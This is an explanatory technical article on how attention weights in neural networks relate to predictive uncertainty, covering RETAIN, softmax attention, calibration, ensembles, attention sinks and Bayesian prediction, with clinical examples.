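# Attention mechanisms and uncertainty in safety-critical prediction

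## How attention works and how uncertainty is measured

Attention is a component of a neural network that assigns a weight to each part of an input, such as the words in a sentence or the visits or laboratory measurements in a medical record. The weights add up to one, and parts with larger weights contribute more when the network combines them into a prediction. Researchers introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. It later became the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and many models that predict illness from patient records now use it.

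When such a model helps to decide a treatment, its users need to know how far to trust a given prediction. Attention weights are not enough to judge this, although they resemble probabilities in that they are never negative and sum to one. A model can fail in three separate ways. The weights can fall on the wrong measurement, the predicted probability can differ from how often the event happens, and the model can give a confident prediction for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Ruling out one of these failures does not rule out the other two.

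### From a patient record to a risk

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) examines the record of one patient of Sutter Health, an American health system. For some time the patient had only skin problems: a skin disorder, a benign growth and a lesion that was removed. Later visits recorded an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and the patient was then diagnosed with heart failure. The paper's model, also named RETAIN, computed a heart-failure risk of 0.2474 from the visits before the diagnosis.

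The model first turns the codes of each visit into a vector, a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running state along, then goes through the visits from latest to earliest and gives each one an attention score. The softmax function converts these scores into attention weights that sum to one. A second recurrent network produces a set of multipliers for each visit, so that the model can emphasise one diagnosis within a visit over another. Finally, the model multiplies each visit vector by its weight and multipliers, adds up the results, and uses an output layer to turn the sum into a probability.

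The old skin codes contributed little to this patient's risk and the recent heart codes contributed a lot, as a cardiologist would hope. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the risk to 9.0%. When Choi and colleagues added two drugs for the irregular heartbeat to the record, the risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. Each contribution they plotted is a product of the attention weight, the multipliers and the output layer, and can be negative, as it was for the two drugs. The attention weight alone cannot be negative, and it shows which visit counted but not whether that visit raised or lowered the risk, or which code was responsible.

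The study compared 3,884 patients who developed heart failure with 28,903 who did not, so about 12% of its patients were cases. The risk of 0.2474 is roughly double that share, and it is not the chance of heart failure for a person picked from the general population. A doctor also cannot tell from 0.2474 alone whether it is based on thousands of similar records or a handful.

### Queries, keys and values

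Most attention layers today follow the scheme of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. The layer works with three kinds of vector, all of them learned. A query represents what the current prediction needs. Each part of the input has a key, which the layer compares with the query, and a value, which is the content that the part contributes. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$,

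$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j .$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention score, $a_j$ is the attention weight and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The middle formula is softmax.

Suppose a hospital patient has three measurements and the query is (2, 1, 0, 1). The vectors have four entries, so the layer divides each dot product by 2, the square root of four. Each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

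| Measurement | Key | Query · key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Blood pressure | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Temperature | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | −1.0 | −0.09 |

The output is 1.36. If the final layer subtracts 2 and applies the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the predicted risk is about 35%. Softmax divides the exponentiated scores by their sum, 11.11, which is called the normaliser. It then discards the normaliser, so later steps can't use it.

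Attention scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With vectors of length 64, a typical dot product is about 8 away from zero. A gap of 8 between two scores gives one part of the input almost 3,000 times the weight of the other, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training is very slow in that range. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7. How sharply the weights concentrate therefore depends partly on a constant that the designers chose for training.

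Attention predates the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added it to a recurrent translation system that had previously compressed each source sentence into one vector. Before writing each French word, the decoder scored every English word against its current state, converted the scores to weights with softmax, and took the weighted sum of the English words' vectors. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. RETAIN uses a similar form of attention, but its query is a single learned vector that is the same for every patient.

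The habit of treating attention weights as probabilities probably owes something to Bahdanau and colleagues, who described each weight as the probability that a French word is aligned to a given English word. Yet their network computes the weights directly rather than inferring an alignment from evidence, and training adjusts them only so far as that improves the translation. In one of their examples, the decoder translates "the man" as "l' homme". It gives weight to both English words because it needs both to choose "l'" over "le", "la" or "les". The split in weight does not indicate doubt about which English word is the right one.

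In self-attention, the form that transformers use, every part of the input has a query, a key and a value. In a record of fifty visits, each visit therefore has its own fifty weights, one for every visit in the record. Information passes between any two visits in a single step, whereas a recurrent network has to carry it through all the visits in between. Transformers also run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. The original transformer encoder had six layers with eight heads each. A model's allocation is the whole set of attention weights it gives to one input. In RETAIN the allocation is a single list of visit weights, while in the original encoder it is 48 tables, one per head. From the encoder's second layer on, the weights apply to mixtures of the original parts.

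### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, and more training data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no way to learn the result of the toss before the coin lands. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, make the same distinction for deep networks.

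The source of a prediction's uncertainty matters when someone can wait, order another test or collect more data before acting. If they must act at once, it may make no difference.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift when new measurements are added. Two groups of patients who overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added, which removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. The drugs in the RETAIN case are one such addition, because any difference that treatment makes to the outcome looks like chance when the record leaves out medication. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

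A single network returns a single probability, and that number cannot show how many other answers the training data would have allowed. The Bayesian remedy is the posterior predictive distribution, the probabilities of the outcome after averaging over every explanation still compatible with the evidence:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid \mathcal D)\,dw ,$$

where $x$ is the patient, $\mathcal D$ the training data and $w$ the parameters of the network. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. In practice people average the predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ of a few networks, or of a few randomised runs of one network, and look at how far these members disagree.

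The usual measure of disagreement starts from entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly in two:

$$H\Big(\tfrac1M\sum_m p_m\Big)=\tfrac1M\sum_m H(p_m)\;+\;I .$$

The mean entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$, the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, represents epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) is an early source for this subtraction and uses it to decide what data to collect next.

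If two models both give a patient a 0.5 chance of dying, their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement. If the models give another patient chances of 0.99 and 0.01, the average and its entropy are the same, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so about 0.92 bits come from disagreement. A doctor who sees only the average cannot distinguish the two patients. For the first patient, more records of the same sort would probably not help, though a new kind of test might. For the second, at least one of the models is badly wrong, and more data could show which.

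These cases flatter the formula. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics and dispute that the terms measure what their names promise. Their main exhibit is a learner with no idea at all, for whom every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its highest there, and it is not:

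| Plausible probabilities of the event | Total entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the learner computes the aleatoric term from its own beliefs. Whenever those beliefs are wrong, the aleatoric estimate is wrong too, by an amount that nobody can determine without the true probabilities. Averaging over five or ten networks, the usual number, also gives only a coarse approximation of the integral.

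Some researchers instead split the variance of each outcome and treat the variance of the members' probabilities as the epistemic part. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split, arguing that it avoids the known faults of mutual information, including the failure under complete ignorance. The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt that it avoids this failure, since complete ignorance scores 0.08 there and two opposed models score 0.24. The question is still open, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) counts many competing definitions of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the current literature. In practice, an ensemble's "epistemic" score measures disagreement among its members, and each application needs its own test of whether that disagreement tracks missing knowledge.

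### Calibration, and what an average can hide

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. A reliability diagram shows this as a picture. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin, and a calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number,

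$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins $B_m$, weighted by the number of the $n$ predictions in each. The result depends on how one draws the bins, which is a reason not to make much of small differences between models.

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still understate the risk for a subgroup. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 200 die, and a model gives every patient a 20% risk of death. All the predictions fall in one bin, where the predicted risk matches the death rate, so the ECE is zero. But 50 of the 100 patients with kidney disease die, so the model understates their 50% risk by a factor of 2.5.

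A second model separates the groups, giving 50% to the kidney patients and 16.7% to the rest. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE does not distinguish the two models, but other measures do. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and lower is better. It is 0.16 for the first model and 0.15 for the second. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. It rises from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.59. Unlike ECE, AUROC depends only on the ranking of patients, so it does not measure calibration. For example, halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

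The same thing can happen with real patients. In *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model on 7,664 men with prostate cancer to predict death from the disease within 13 years. All three reached an AUROC of about 0.86 and an ECE of 0.011, but they differed markedly in which men they flagged as epistemically uncertain. Figures for the whole cohort could not have revealed this difference, which matters because a patient wants to know about his own case.

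Poor calibration on average is also common. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but far more overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. However, Gillis and Trappenberg cite work from 2021 in which newer networks were often better calibrated without any correction.

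All these measures assume that new patients resemble those in the training data. An out-of-distribution input is a case unlike that data, such as a scan from a different type of machine or a patient with a disease absent from the records. *UQMIA* (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026) explains that a softmax output adds up to one for such an input just as for any other, and that a high score does not mean the case is familiar. Researchers test for this problem by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and computing how well an uncertainty score separates them, usually by AUROC. This AUROC measures how well the score detects unfamiliar cases and is separate from the AUROC for predicting deaths, although papers often print both in the same table.

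Selective prediction uses an uncertainty score to let a model decline its least certain cases, which in a hospital means passing them to a clinician. A risk–coverage curve shows the results by plotting the error rate on the cases the model answers against the share of cases it answers. Suppose both models in the invented ward predict survival for everyone and are wrong about 20% of patients. The second model can pass on the 100 kidney patients, which lowers its error rate to 16.7% on the other 900. The first model has no basis for choosing whom to pass on, despite its perfect ECE.

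### Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and temperature scaling

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at every step so that the network does not depend on any few of them. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps this random switching on at prediction time. The network processes the same patient's data repeatedly, and the mean of the outputs serves as the prediction and their spread as the measure of uncertainty. The method is easy to adopt because many networks already train with dropout (the original transformer switched off 10%) and the only extra computation is the repeated runs. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate sets both the strength of the training technique and the size of the uncertainty, though one number need not suit both. They also note that the networks dropout produces are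 close variations on one solution, so they tend to agree too much on inputs far from the training data.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, usually about five, trained separately from different random starting parameters. The networks' predictions are averaged, and their disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. Ensembles have beaten Monte Carlo dropout in benchmarks, especially when the test data differ from the training data. The usual explanation is that separate training runs tend to find quite different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as using one. Part of the ensemble's advantage also disappears when the single networks are properly calibrated first, and on the prostate-cancer data even an ensemble of 500 networks gave misleading estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

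Temperature scaling changes only the last step of a finished model. It divides the output scores $z$ by one number $T$, fitted on held-out data, before the final softmax, so the prediction becomes $\text{softmax}(z/T)$. Overconfident networks need a $T$ above 1, which "softens" the probabilities, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) puts it. With two classes scored 3 and 0, $T=2$ lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. The predicted class stays the same, and so does the accuracy. The division resembles the one by $\sqrt{d_k}$ inside an attention layer, but it happens at the network's output and leaves every attention weight unchanged. It also adds no information about the patient. Two patients with the same scores before the division have the same probabilities after it, so no choice of $T$ would have helped the kidney patients on the invented ward.

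## What attention weights leave out

Softmax attention weights depend only on the differences between attention scores. The overall level of the scores reflects how well the query matches the keys in total, but it survives only in the normaliser, which the layer discards. This loss matters for uncertainty because someone who sees only the weights or the output cannot tell whether the query matched the keys well or hardly at all. Temperature scaling in a later layer cannot restore this information.

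The algebra is undisputed, but it is debatable whether the normaliser measures evidence and whether the rest of a network can make up for losing it.

### Different scores, same weights

Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_l e^{s_l+c}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}} .$$

Two measurements with scores of 2 and 0 receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two with scores of −8 and −10, although the normaliser falls from 8.39 to 0.00038. Similarly, if the scores for the hospital patient's lactate, blood pressure and temperature readings all drop by 10, the output is still 1.36 and the predicted risk is still 35%, while the normaliser falls from 11.11 to 0.0005.

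Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. Programmers use this property to stop large scores from overflowing a computer's number format when exponentiated. The usual "safe softmax", which *FLASH-D* (2025) describes, first subtracts the largest score from all of them. But the property also means that the training loss does not push the scores' overall level toward anything meaningful. The normaliser depends on that level, so although it is easy to read from a trained model, it does not necessarily track evidence.

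Softmax can discard the number of inputs in the same way as the level of the scores. *What Softmax Throws Away* (Yu and Ha, 2026) considers the case where the same pattern of evidence is repeated. If the patient's record held each of the three readings twenty times, the weighted sum and the normaliser would both be twenty times larger, and the output would again be 1.36. Real repeat measurements differ a little and carry different time stamps, so the cancellation is rarely this exact, but the output is still an average and does not show how many readings went into it.

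### Attention as kernel regression

A method from classical statistics shows what the normaliser would measure under the right conditions. Nadaraya–Watson regression estimates an unknown value at a new point by averaging the known values, with more weight on those nearby. A kernel, a function that shrinks with distance, sets the weights. With a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, the estimate at a query $q$ is

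$$\hat f(q)=\frac{\sum_j K(q,k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_l K(q,k_l)},\qquad K(q,k)=e^{-\|q-k\|^2/2h^2}.$$

Attention uses dot products instead of distances, but the two are related by $q\cdot k_j=\tfrac12\|q\|^2+\tfrac12\|k_j\|^2-\tfrac12\|q-k_j\|^2$. Dividing by $h^2$ and exponentiating gives

$$e^{q\cdot k_j/h^2}=e^{\|q\|^2/2h^2}\;e^{\|k_j\|^2/2h^2}\;K(q,k_j).$$

The first factor is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. The second also cancels if all the keys have the same length, leaving the Nadaraya–Watson formula. Choosing $h^2=\sqrt{d_k}$ gives the standard attention layer. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all queries and keys have length one, which a standard layer does not enforce. *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2026) proves the general version, in which the factor $e^{\|k_j\|^2/2h^2}$ stays in the formula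 and a long key gets more weight than its distance from the query alone would give it.

*Elliptical Attention* (Nielsen, Teo and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula from a model of the data in which each value is an unknown function of its key plus random noise. In this derivation, the denominator estimates, up to a constant, the density of keys around the query. The paper also cites the standard result that the variance of such an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples near the query. The formula therefore divides out the quantity that indicates how noisy the resulting average is.

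Take two keys, at 0 and 1, and a kernel of width 1.

| Query | Kernel value, key at 0 | Kernel value, key at 1 | Total | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.835 | 0.923 | 1.76 | 0.475 and 0.525 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00007 and 0.99993 |

Suppose the key at 0 is a past patient who survived (value 0) and the key at 1 is a past patient who died (value 1). For a new patient at 0.6, the estimated risk of death is 0.525. For a patient at 10, who resembles neither, it is 0.99993. The weights favor one past patient most strongly where the data provide almost no information about the new one. Gaussian process regression, a related method, avoids this by also returning a variance that grows with distance from the data.

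Reporting a layer's normaliser is not enough to show how near a query is to the keys, because the normaliser sums the query's match by dot product and so also depends on the query's length. In the example, the keys at 0 and 1 differ in length, so plain dot products would not reproduce the weights. Ilin and colleagues solve this by giving each key an extra coordinate, which here subtracts half the key's square from its score. The query at 0.6 then has scores of 0 and 0.1 and a normaliser of 2.1, while the query at 10 has scores of 0 and 9.5 and a normaliser of about 13,400. The raw normaliser rises by a factor of more than 6,000 as the query leaves the data, because a long query has large dot products with keys that point in its direction. Only multiplying by $e^{-\|q\|^2/2h^2}$, a factor that cancels in softmax, corrects for the query's length and brings the normaliser at 10 down to 2.6 ×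 10⁻¹⁸.

With that correction, Ilin and colleagues show that a single attention layer can compute an exact kernel density estimate if it exposes the logarithm of its normaliser. They also explain why the layer's ordinary output is not enough. If three points lie at 0, $a$ and $-a$, and the query is at 0, the weighted average of the points is 0 by symmetry for any $a$. But with a kernel of width 1, the total kernel value is 2.76 when $a$ is 0.5 and 1.02 when $a$ is 3.

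In this arrangement the weights would still determine the total, because one point sits exactly on the query. Its kernel value is 1, so its weight is 1 divided by the total. When no key coincides with the query, even the complete row of weights does not determine the total. This is generally the case in transformers, even in self-attention, because separate learned projections produce a token's query and its key.

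With other kernels, a lack of evidence is easier to notice. The Epanechnikov kernel drops to exactly zero beyond a fixed distance, so for the query at 10, every kernel value would be zero and the weights would be 0/0, which is undefined. Santos and colleagues treat this as a defect, which it is for training, and describe ways to repair it. One is sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give some inputs a weight of exactly zero. In kernel terms, it adjusts the width for each query until the weights sum to one. This always produces an answer, but it hides the fact that the nearest key may be far away, so a doctor might prefer the undefined result.

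### Spread-out weights and doubt

Attention weights don't preserve the level of the scores, but the way the weights are distributed might serve as a substitute. The common candidate is attention entropy, which applies the entropy formula to attention weights instead of outcome probabilities. It is zero when one input receives all the weight and largest when all inputs receive equal weight. People often treat low entropy as confidence. For example, *Polyphonia* (2026), which presents a system for changing the instruments in a music recording, takes a peaked distribution as a sign that the model is "confidently attending" to particular features.

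Attention entropy depends only on how the model divides its weight, not on what the values are, whether they agree, or whether any of them deserve weight. If a patient has eight lactate readings, all close to 2.0, and the model weights them equally, the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight inputs, even though the readings agree and their average is as reliable as the data allow. If another patient's oxygen sensor has slipped off the finger and the model puts 99% of its weight on the false reading, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. If a third patient's record contains only two measurements, both irrelevant to the question, with scores of −8 and −10, their weights must still sum to one, and the entropy is 0.53 bits, the same as for scores of 2 and 0.

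*DeCoDrift* (2026), on image segmentation, also concludes that neither high nor low attention entropy is always better. Concentrated attention may be fixed on the wrong object, and diffuse attention may be properly using wide context, as in the French translation of "the man".

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the entropy of the attention behind each token with the entropy of the language model's prediction for the next token, over 97,995 tokens of generated reasoning. The correlation was −0.19, so one quantity accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other, and the sign is the opposite of what one would expect if diffuse attention indicated uncertainty. Their default measure averages all the heads in one middle layer, which could hide a stronger relation in particular heads. Predictive entropy is also the model's own uncertainty, which may itself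 be wrong. Still, the result gives little support for using average attention entropy as a stand-in for uncertainty.

### Attention sinks

When no input is relevant, which is common, trained transformers put most of the weight on a token that carries almost no information, usually the first one in the sequence. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used language models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Older language models use punctuation and separator tokens as sinks, and image models use patches of empty background. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calculates that in a context of 160 tokens, a first token with half of the weight gets about 80 times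 an even share.

The usual explanation starts from the rule that attention weights must sum to one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that a layer therefore cannot reduce all its weights at once, even where no token should attract strong attention. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for every position, so an output of zero leaves that vector unchanged. A head that has nothing to contribute can produce a near-zero output by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

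*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much weight a token with a short value vector must receive to keep the attention output small. Suppose that token's value vector has length at most $c_0$, and all the others have a component of at least $c_1$ in some shared direction, so they cannot cancel out. To keep the output's length at or below $\delta$, the short-valued token must receive a weight of at least $(c_1-\delta)/(c_0+c_1)$. With $c_1=1$ and $c_0=\delta=0.05$, the minimum weight is about 90%.

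Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that these networks must form attention sinks to solve one kind of task. Every sequence begins with a fixed start token that has no content, and one later position, chosen at random, holds a trigger token. All tokens after the first carry random content from a continuous distribution, and separate markers identify the start token, the trigger and the ordinary tokens. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the start token, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

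The theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer and its worst error over all possible inputs. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if this error is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the layer gives the start token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every position except the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. If the layer gives an ordinary token appreciable weight at a position where the output should be zero, it must map that token's content to nearly zero. But the same mapping applies at the trigger, where the output must depend on that content, so the layer would fail. Only the start token can have a value of zero without causing this failure.

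For networks of several layers, the result guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. The proof extends to any rule under which the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and an extra input never raises the weight of an existing one. It does not extend to ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the number of positions instead of by the sum. ReLU attention allows all the weights to be zero at once, and Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU layer that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. In experiments on sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models put almost all their weight on the start token at positions other than the trigger, while ReLU models put almost none there.

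The task is artificial, but some attention heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to one in Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, and to another in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on encyclopedia text. The theorem does not prove that every sink in a large model arises for this reason, and one head in Ran-Milo's own four-layer network had no sink.

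### Giving the layer a null option

If a trained network improvises a way of attending to nothing, designers can build one in. The simplest version, which Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad a_{\text{null}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_l e^{s_l}} .$$

The null option has a fixed score of 0 and a value of zero. The real inputs keep the same relative weights, but their total weight can now fall towards zero.

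| Scores | Softmax weights | Weights with null option | Null weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.79 and 0.11 | 0.11 |
| −8 and −10 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.0003 and 0.00005 | 0.9996 |

The two cases now differ. The null weight also determines the lost number, since the sum of the exponentiated scores equals $1/a_{\text{null}}-1$. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight language models, uses a variant in which each head learns the null score instead of keeping it at 0, and the layer then drops the null weight without rescaling the others. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that adding a constant to the scores of the real inputs alone therefore changes how much weight they receive, whereas adding it to the null score as well still cancels out. Another approach, gated attention, leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. *Attention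 Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how a small learned function computes this number from the current token.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, compared several of these designs in short training runs of language models with 340 million parameters. They counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of the weight on average:

| Design | Heads with a first-token sink |
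|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 35% |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 16% |
| Learned null score, as in GPT-OSS | 9% |
| Gated attention | 2% |
| Softpick | 0% |

Softpick, a proposed alternative to softmax, gives inputs with negative scores a weight of zero but still counts them in the denominator, so the weights need not sum to one. Models using Softpick matched softmax models on benchmarks at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, where their accuracy at predicting a passage's last word was 44%, compared with 49% for softmax.

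Sinks persist in some models that no longer seem to need them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a learned null score to a language model. The null score absorbed most of the sink weight in some heads, but in others the first token kept it. The developers saw no clear gain in prediction and left the feature out. GPT-OSS also still has first-token sinks in its middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that sinks persist because the null score has no value vector, so a head cannot use it to add a constant to the running vector, as it can with a real token. If so, weight on a sink sometimes serves a purpose and does not always mean that the head found nothing relevant.

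### Whether the rest of the network can make up the loss

The argument so far concerns only one row of weights or the output of one layer. A defender of attention can reply that a transformer has many heads and layers, that its value vectors can carry any information training puts there, and that attention sinks already provide a reference point. This is a good reply, and it weakens the argument somewhat.

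If one input acts as a sink with score $s_0$, its weight is $1/(1+\sum_{j\neq 0}e^{s_j-s_0})$, which is the null formula with $s_0$ in place of 0. A standard softmax row with a sink therefore shows the total match of the other inputs relative to the sink. Value vectors can pass this information on. If every real input has a 1 in some coordinate of its value vector and the sink has a 0 there, the output in that coordinate equals the share of weight on real inputs, which later layers can use. Without a sink, that output would always be 1, however good or bad the match.

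A clinician wants to know whether the record contains enough to support a prediction, and sink weight does not reliably measure this. The sink's score is a dot product with the query, so the reference point for the other scores changes from one query to the next. High sink weight can also mean that the head's task does not arise in the input, as with the Llama head that goes dormant on ordinary prose.

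The best evidence for the defence comes from the same paper as the remark about the missing normaliser. Ilin and colleagues trained a transformer on samples from random mixtures of Gaussian distributions to output the density at each point. Its core is a standard encoder with no special output for the normaliser. In 100 dimensions, its mean squared error on the log density was 20.8, against 781 for the better of two kernel estimates. So a whole network can supply what a single layer's output lacks, and a later section describes trained networks that recover the full uncertainty of a Bayesian calculation. But this network learned density because density was its training target, and it depended on a preprocessing step that rescales the data. In one dimension, removing that step made the error 13 times as large on data at unfamiliar scales, so without it the network would be little use for detecting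 unfamiliar data.

Yu and Ha give reason for caution when models train on outcomes alone, as predictive models in medicine usually do. They changed the denominator of softmax so that the output vector becomes longer when the weight is spread over more inputs. With their usual setting, twenty copies of the same evidence make it 31% longer. This restores a kind of count but not the level of the scores, so scores of 2 and 0 remain indistinguishable from −8 and −10.

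The change slightly improved predictions in most tests on networks of interactions over time. In a question-answering task, it made information available that the model did not use. A simple classifier reading the internal vectors could detect whether all the supporting passages were present with an AUROC of 0.79 instead of 0.58, but the model's own judgement stayed at about 0.61. In a model that predicts where and when events will happen, the signal appeared at the output of the attention layer but was lost at the next step, layer normalisation. This routine transformer operation rescales each vector to a standard size, which removed the count because it was encoded in the vector's length. Moving the normalisation in front of the attention layer preserved the signal. Two clinical models with the same attention layer could differ in where they apply normalisation, and their attention weights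 would not show the difference.

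## Attention networks that compute Bayesian predictions

A whole network can provide the information about uncertainty that a single attention layer discards. The best evidence comes from artificial tasks for which the correct probabilities are known exactly. Small transformers trained on such tasks reproduced these probabilities almost perfectly, and a theorem explains why ordinary training moves them toward the correct values. Models built on the same idea now predict outcomes from tables of medical data.

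This uncertainty is about a hidden fact of the task, such as how often patients at one hospital respond to a drug. It does not include uncertainty about the network's weights or about whether a new task differs from all the training tasks.

### Why cross-entropy training favours Bayesian predictions

Most classifiers are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the training data come from many tasks, each with its own hidden variable $\theta$. The model receives a context $c$ of solved examples from one task and must predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$. In the drug example, $\theta$ is the response rate at one hospital and $c$ lists the responses so far.

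For a given $x$ and $c$, let $p$ be the true distribution of outcomes and $q$ the model's prediction. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore outputs $p(y\mid x,c)$ in every case, and if $x$ alone carries no information about $\theta$, the rules of probability give

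$$p(y\mid x,c)=\int p(\theta\mid c)\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,d\theta .$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution, with the hidden variable $\theta$ in the place that the network's weights took earlier.

Suppose response rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across hospitals. After $k$ responses in $n$ patients at one hospital, the posterior predictive probability that the next patient responds is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is 0.80 after three responses in three patients and 0.97 after thirty in thirty. A softmax layer that averages the outcomes returns 1 in both cases. But if the layer also has two fixed tokens, with values 1 and 0, and gives every token the same score, its output is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The two fixed tokens act as the prior, so a single attention layer can compute the exact Bayesian prediction on this task.

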